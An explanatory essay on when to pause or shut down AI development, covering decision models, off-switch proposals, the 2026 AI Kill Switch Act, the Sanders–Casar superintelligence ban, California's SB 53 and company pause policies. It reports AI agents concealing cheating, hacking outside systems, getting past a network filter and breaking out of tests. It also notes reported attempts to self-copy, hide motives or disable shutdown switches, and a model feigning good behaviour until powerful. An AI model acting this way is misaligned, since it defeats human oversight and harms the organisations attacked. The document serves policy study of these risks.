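The pause does so well partly because the example assumes it removes the whole danger of delay, which a real pause might not do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use, and a pause in development stops only the first. If the pause removed half of w, w would have to be above about 11 per cent for the pause to be better than waiting.

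The drastic measure might not work either. If it removed only a fifth of the danger, officials would have much less reason to keep it available, and the pause would be better than waiting only when w was above about 36 per cent.

### When waiting teaches little

The example also assumes that a year is enough to learn the truth. If officials learn nothing, they will face the same choice next year, and waiting can only make things worse. A pause followed by the drastic measure would lead to a loss of 65, compared with 60 for using the measure at once.

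A pause can still be better than immediate action if officials might not learn the truth. If they are equally likely to learn the truth or nothing, the average loss with a pause is 38, much less than the 60 from immediate action. The pause remains better as long as the chance of learning the truth is above about 9 per cent. Waiting without a pause is less robust. With an even chance of learning the truth, it beats immediate action only if w is below about 29 per cent.

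Anyone who asks for more time should be able to say what they expect to find out. In an emergency, investigators might trace the AI's copies within a day. Researchers might use a preventive halt to learn how to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, but nobody knows how long that would take.

A pause could also slow the learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some dangers become clear with time, but others may appear only when companies build or release a more capable system. Suppose carrying on gives officials an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth and a pause gives them only 40 per cent. The pause is then better only if w is above about 28 per cent, rather than 5 per cent.

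Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a speed limit over a complete halt or no restriction. A regulator caps how much a company can scale up its technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. This preserves the option of halting later while letting the company scale up enough to learn something. They prove that a well-chosen limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from everyone else's. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

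These are strong results, but the regulator in the model can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap perfectly. A real regulator may struggle to do either, especially if the company is abroad.

### Slower adoption when a disaster is possible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI that could prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it a little less likely.

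In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and each of these suffers damage worth between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent.

The planner adopts the new technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it, so the least dangerous sectors switch first. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. In this model, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, partly because the new technology is assumed to start out no better than the old.

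If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. When the long-run benefits are enormous, a delay of a few years takes away only a small part of them, whereas a disaster could spoil the rest. The result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where it would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

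Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use, or requiring high-risk sectors to wait while low-risk ones use it freely.

For someone deciding whether to halt AI development, the model is suggestive at best. It concerns how widely people use a technology, whereas a dangerous AI might escape from a laboratory before any sector had adopted it. It measures the disaster in lost output, so it doesn't really cover extinction. It works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 per cent in the model, so it can't include the 10 per cent growth in Jones's model. It also assumes that how much society uses the technology doesn't affect how fast it learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that if early use teaches people how to be safe,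 some experimenting may be worthwhile.

Their argument does undermine the claim that AI is too valuable to delay, at least for people who will live to enjoy its benefits.

### Building an off switch before deciding to use it

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say they think AI development should stop worldwide, perhaps for decades. They accept that there isn't enough political support for this, so their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They want governments to start building the means to halt now, because without them the option doesn't exist. Both work on MIRI's technical governance team, and the paper gives the team's view rather than the institute's.

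The proposed "Off Switch" is a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere and keep them shut. Officials would need to know where the advanced chips are, have the legal power to order them shut down, and agree on who gives the order. The switch could have several levels, from stopping one rogue system to imposing a long moratorium on development. A first version might cover only the United States.

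An off switch could appeal even to people who don't want a halt, because it has option value. In the two-period example, officials with no measure available face an expected loss of 100. If they have one ready and w is 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is only 24.8. Having the measure is worth the difference, about 75, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that they will never need it. But the case for an off switch depends on whether it would work, since a measure that removed only a fifth of the danger would be worth only about 11.

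Governments could also lose the option as dangerous systems come to need fewer chips and, Barnett and Scher add, as countries learn to make their own chips. A halt might be impossible to enforce if a dangerous model's weights were freely available. If governments wait to build the switch until they are sure they need it, it could be too late.

Sceptics can reply that the switch would be less neutral than it sounds. Governments would have to monitor chips and data centres from the start, even if they never ordered a halt. An agency created to prepare for a halt might come to favour one, as Gardiner feared of geoengineering research. Making a halt easier to order would also make it easier to order by mistake. Barnett and Scher's open questions include how to balance false alarms against missed threats, and how to stop a hostile AI from using the switch to turn off its rivals.

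These objections apply much more to the power to order a worldwide halt than to preparations for one. A register of large data centres and a clear chain of command would be useful in almost any AI emergency, and neither would shut anything down.

### How a pause could backfire

The two-period example assumes that officials can end the pause whenever they like. Sims counts "political inflexibility" among the things that make a policy hard to reverse, and it could affect AI policy too. An official who lifts a pause will be blamed if anything goes wrong, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if she had lifted it sooner.

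Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters if advanced AI would be very valuable. Suppose that giving it up for good would mean a loss of 400 in the example and that w is 20 per cent. The pause is then better than waiting only if that chance is below about 3.5 per cent. Governments could reduce the chance by making a pause expire unless legislators renewed it, though it might then lapse before researchers had learned anything. A later generation could lift a ban that had lasted too long, but it could not undo an extinction.

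Another worry is that chips would pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended. In Gan's scenario, the computing power available to a leading company doubles every six months, so after a one-year pause the company would have four times as much. If it resumed using half of that to build stronger models, its research would restart at twice the speed it would have had without the pause. People would then have less time to notice problems at each stage.

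Gan proposes limiting the restart. After a year's delay, the company could keep to its original schedule by using an eighth of its computing power for this research instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to stay within set limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. The inputs are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. But the scenario shows that a build-up of chips is mainly an argument against ending a pause all at once.

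A ban that covers only the release of new systems could lead to a worse jump in capability. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect investors to keep funding research while trying to overturn or evade such a ban. When it ended, very capable systems would arrive together, without the gradual testing that ordinary use provides. Sterri and Skjelbred also warn that a ban lasting decades might stall research into controlling AI, or even stigmatise it. People would then learn little during a long wait, which is when waiting is least useful.

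Bostrom prefers a late pause, partly because safety research may be more productive once researchers have better models to study. But Gan points out that a late pause can't make up for the risks people have already taken.

A pause may also entrench whoever controls it. Companies with the strongest models would keep them while the rules stopped newcomers from catching up. Governments enforcing a ban might secretly exempt themselves. At worst, a few officials with sole access to advanced AI could make their power permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

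Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful, permanent political order as medium under their own plan, the same as under today's light regulation and lower than if the United States raced to dominate AI alone. They think a treaty with the same obligations for every country would be hard to hijack. Those ratings are only their judgement, and a treaty that starts out fair can become less so. The risk would be much smaller in a two-year pause that left existing models in use than in a moratorium lasting decades.

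### Waiting for an accident

Some people would wait for an accident serious enough to persuade the public. Sterri and Skjelbred examine a version of this idea from Cappelen and colleagues, who doubt that governments will ban dangerous AI research until people have seen it do harm. If they are right, safety work that prevents small accidents might make a fatal one more likely by keeping the public complacent. Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that it could be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

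Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. The accident's victims would be in much the same position as the patients in a blackout. But the case for the blackout is stronger in one way, because a blackout might stop an AI directly, whereas an accident helps only if politicians respond as hoped.

They also doubt that it would work. People who profit from AI could describe a minor accident as a technical fault that engineers can fix. If lax security explains the attack on Hugging Face, as Misra thinks, such events are hard to use as an argument for a ban. An accident large enough to remove all doubt might leave nobody able to respond. There might also be no warning if a dangerous AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

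In the two-period example, a lack of warning makes w larger. If a real threat would produce a survivable accident only half the time, w is 50 per cent and the loss from waiting is 53, plus any harm from the accident. That is only slightly less than the loss from using the drastic measure immediately, and nearly five times the loss from the pause.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather draw on public anger about jobs lost to AI, and suggest that supporters of a ban might even oppose policies that soften the losses. They admit this is ethically dubious. Relying on anger also has some of the same weaknesses as waiting for an accident, since the anger might come too late or lead to an authoritarian government instead of a ban.

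A more defensible plan is to try to prevent every accident but prepare to learn from those that happen anyway. Sterri and Skjelbred note that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they cited it as a reason for a ban. Legislators could agree beforehand on which events would trigger an investigation or a temporary pause, so that they didn't have to argue about what an accident meant right after it happened. Barnett and Scher also suggest controlled demonstrations, in which researchers show what a dangerous system would do without letting it hurt anyone. These would persuade fewer people than a real disaster, and companies could dismiss them as artificial, but researchers could repeat them whenever a new model appeared.

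## Triggers in bills, laws and company policies

American lawmakers spent much of 2026 trying to define which events should trigger the shutdown of an AI, and they had several incidents to work from. In the July attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in its test gave it internet access. None of the federal bills that cite these incidents had become law by early December.

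### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also called H.R. 9917, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. The company would also have to offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would make these companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and could order them to use it after a "covered incident". Any of four events would count:

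1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. People lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

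Only the trigger about deaths and damage requires any harm. Its two figures are consistent, since ten deaths at the usual American value of $10 million per life come to $100 million. An order can't undo those deaths, so they matter as evidence of what the system might do next, and that evidence can be weak. If a hospital's AI gave ten patients the wrong dose and engineers had already fixed the fault, there would be little reason to shut it down.

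The bill defines lost control very broadly. A customer-service AI that handed out refunds to improve its ratings would be pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so officials could act against it if they read the bill literally. But any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For example, they could have the company suspend one account and leave everyone else's access alone. When they write the rules on shutdown capability, officials would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving the services that rely on it to a backup, and whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

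However, the bill compares the response with the incident rather than with what might follow. An AI that secretly copied its weights to a foreign server could deserve a much stronger response than one that had caused a $100 million accident, even if the copying had harmed nobody yet. Officials could reasonably treat the copying as very serious by its nature, though a company would probably dispute this in court.

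A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Investigators could then study what went wrong, but a dangerous model would still exist and could be stolen.

The company could ask the department within 48 hours to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Requiring the company to obey first suits an emergency, because a rogue AI could spread during a legal dispute. But a mistaken order would harm the company for days, and the department that issued it would be the first to review it. The bill also sets no date on which an order expires.

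A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover. But a company that took in $50 billion a year from its AI would earn nearly seven times that fine each day, so it might pay and keep running.

### Gaps in the bill

The department could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk of an incident would affect which controls a company had to build, but it wouldn't be enough for an order. Requiring an actual incident gives some protection against false alarms. But if the first incident were an AI escaping onto computers its developer didn't control, the order would come too late to do much good.

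The emergency power also wouldn't cover a dangerous model that hadn't misbehaved. Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. In his press release, he presents the bill as a solution. But a dangerous ability by itself counts as a covered incident only if the model conceals it, so officials in the same position would probably still need the export law.

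The bill's most awkward gap is its exemption for testing. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast asks in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) whether the bill would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The Anthropic and Meta incidents also began in tests, so the exemption could exclude nearly all the events that lawmakers cite as reasons to act.

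The department could reply that a test stops being controlled once the AI breaks out of it. That reading seems sensible, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model might not be covered anyway. Congress could fix this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test. Some exemption is necessary because researchers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and companies would do less of this research if every success could lead to a government order.

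### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of the bill say no law guarantees that developers can turn off their own systems. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring this. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks the bill would also help the industry, because he expects customers to trust companies that can stop their products. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, also supports the bill but says it is not enough to address the risk of extinction.

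Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate shows how little some people understand the technology. He argued that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A bill from Representatives Lawler and Gottheimer would take a similar approach by having a federal agency write standards for tracking AI agents and identifying who runs them.

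Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises nearly the opposite worry, that a clever AI might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch. It says models have already tried all three. If so, a switch may fail when people need it most, whereas Gates's view implies that it's unnecessary for now. Neither is a strong reason to oppose the bill, because a working switch is little burden to keep and would be useful against the many faulty systems that aren't clever enough to escape. But supporters shouldn't expect it to stop the AI they fear most.

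A different Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from the Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch but let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended and might reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy refused because it could cause more delay. Two weeks later a Republican objection also stopped a separate AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Because one objection was enough to stop each bill, these defeats are weak evidence of how a full vote would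 go.

Lieu's own bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when it would otherwise have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear agreement on what a final law should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

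### A pause and a permanent ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would apply before anything had gone wrong. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the two versions are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Other accounts of the bill don't give that figure.

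If Landes is right, the pause would begin at a rather low level of computing. The European Union uses the same figure to decide which models to presume carry a systemic risk, and outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A count of operations is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of danger, partly because methods keep improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below the limit.

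The ban depends on what a system can do, and in September its sponsors described the systems it covers in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released at the start of the month, applied the ban to any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say today's best models already meet that description. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that by 23 September the definition covered an AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that could "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government".

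The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The deception criterion could apply broadly, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

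The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for a person and, for a company, the loss of its right to exist. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the Kill Switch Act would preserve a suspended model. Destroying a superintelligence would prevent anyone from stealing it or turning it back on. But officials couldn't undo the decision if they had misjudged the system, and investigators would lose their best evidence.

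Several employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

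Some of the bill's opponents also worry about superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because a rival might continue. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement but would impose the pause without waiting for one. Trump has said he will "only encourage superintelligence", and the bill has little chance of becoming law while he is president.

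Sanders had proposed a blunter measure in March. His U.S. Senate bill (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its trigger does not depend on how dangerous any particular system is.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

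SB 53 sets a severity but no probability, because it doesn't define "foreseeable and material" as a percentage. This vagueness does less harm than it would in an emergency power, because the law doesn't let officials order a shutdown. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage these risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report any covered incident, even an urgent one, which is far too slow for an AI that is already spreading.

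An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI judges its models mainly by what they can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, as published in 2025, a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company was then supposed to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

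On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level in its policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

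OpenAI's training pauses mostly followed incidents. According to its own account in *Path to Astra*, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The wider pause in September came after an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, though the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

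Nobody died in any of these cases, as far as the public accounts show. The company acted on behaviour that would have been alarming in a more capable system. The Kill Switch Act's triggers about concealment and lost control are meant to catch this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic moved away from fixed triggers in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The change is defensible if a pause by one careful company only lets a less careful one get ahead. But companies are probably most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close, and under the new policy Anthropic would not pause in that situation.

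Anthropic paused anyway, suspending some of its riskier training for several weeks in August and announcing the six-week delay to its next model in November. Outsiders can't predict what would make the company pause again, or for how long. A fixed trigger would be more predictable, but only if the company kept to it when doing so became expensive.

Sanders's office complained in early September that companies had promised to pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards but had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so, according to MeriTalk. The complaint was slightly unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused part of its training, although OpenAI itself chose the trigger and length of the pause and decided when it was safe to resume. The accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September also relies on companies to police themselves, with internal and external auditors assessing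 safety.

### Risk limits in other industries

Casar argues that no other industry lets companies act on their own tolerance for risk. In nuclear power and aviation, for example, regulators set the standards. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents at a nuclear power station should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death. That added risk is roughly one in 2 million a year. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight.

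Current estimates of AI risk far exceed these limits. A 5 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century gives each person a one in 2,000 risk of death per year, which is 1,000 times the nuclear goal. Even the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 0.4 per cent by 2100 is about 100 times the goal. A regulator that held AI to the standards of a nuclear power station would not license it on either estimate.

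Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails from years of records, and then calculate how often several will fail together. Nobody has similar records for an AI that escapes human control, so a company could meet a risk limit of one in 2 million by making optimistic assumptions.

Even in aviation, regulators don't always act on a risk estimate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only the following March, three days after a second crash brought the total number of deaths to 346, once it had evidence that the two crashes were alike. Lawmakers who want a trigger that works before the first disaster should be wary of relying on a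 forecast alone.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise for AI in 2024. Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to work out which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and then test for those abilities. For example, a regulator might accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people. Experts would judge which skills in biology would push the risk above that limit, and the company would halt if a model had them. A laboratory could then measure whether the trigger had been met. Experts would still have to guess, but they would do so in advance and in the open, when they have time to argue about it.

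### Whether any trigger requires a forecast of extinction

| Trigger | Severity it requires | Type of evidence | Response, and whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act: deaths or damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | Harm that has happened | Any step up to shutdown; reversible, since the company keeps the weights |
| Kill Switch Act: resisting shutdown, concealment or lost control | None | Observed behaviour | The same |
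| Sanders and Casar: pause | None | Computing used in training, reportedly | Development stops until rules exist; the lost time stays lost |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Superhuman ability, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | What the system can do | Permanent ban and destruction of the system; not reversible |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable risk, with no percentage | Published safety plans; nothing to reverse |
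| OpenAI: Critical cyber level | Attacks on many well-defended systems | What the system can do | Stricter controls and limited access; reversible |
| OpenAI: September pause | None | An incident in training | Training and other work stop; reversible |

No trigger in the table requires a forecast that humanity will die out. The ban comes closest, but it depends on whether an AI could destroy humanity, not on how likely it is to do so. The ban would also cover any AI able to overthrow the American government, and any AI with superhuman ability in most fields, even if it were entirely harmless. Under another Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, officials would assess "existential threats to humanity", according to congress.wiki, but the assessment would go to Congress and wouldn't stop anything by itself.

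Most of this is consistent with the extinction-only rule, because suspending a model is usually a mild measure. Lawmakers have set low thresholds for steps that do little harm, in line with the break-even calculation. The pause and the ban are harder to reconcile with the rule if the benefits they delay would have saved many lives. But Sanders and Casar presumably don't consider their bill drastic, so it isn't much evidence of what they would accept in an emergency.

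Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is more relevant to drastic measures. It lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether this would allow the president to shut down the internet within the United States. If it does, the law already allows something close to a drastic measure in response to threats far less severe than extinction.

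The law also gives a president who wants the power to shut down networks a reason to blame China for a rogue AI's attack, despite the risk of a war. An attack by China would clearly count as a threat of war, but the same attack by a rogue AI might not, because an AI isn't a country.
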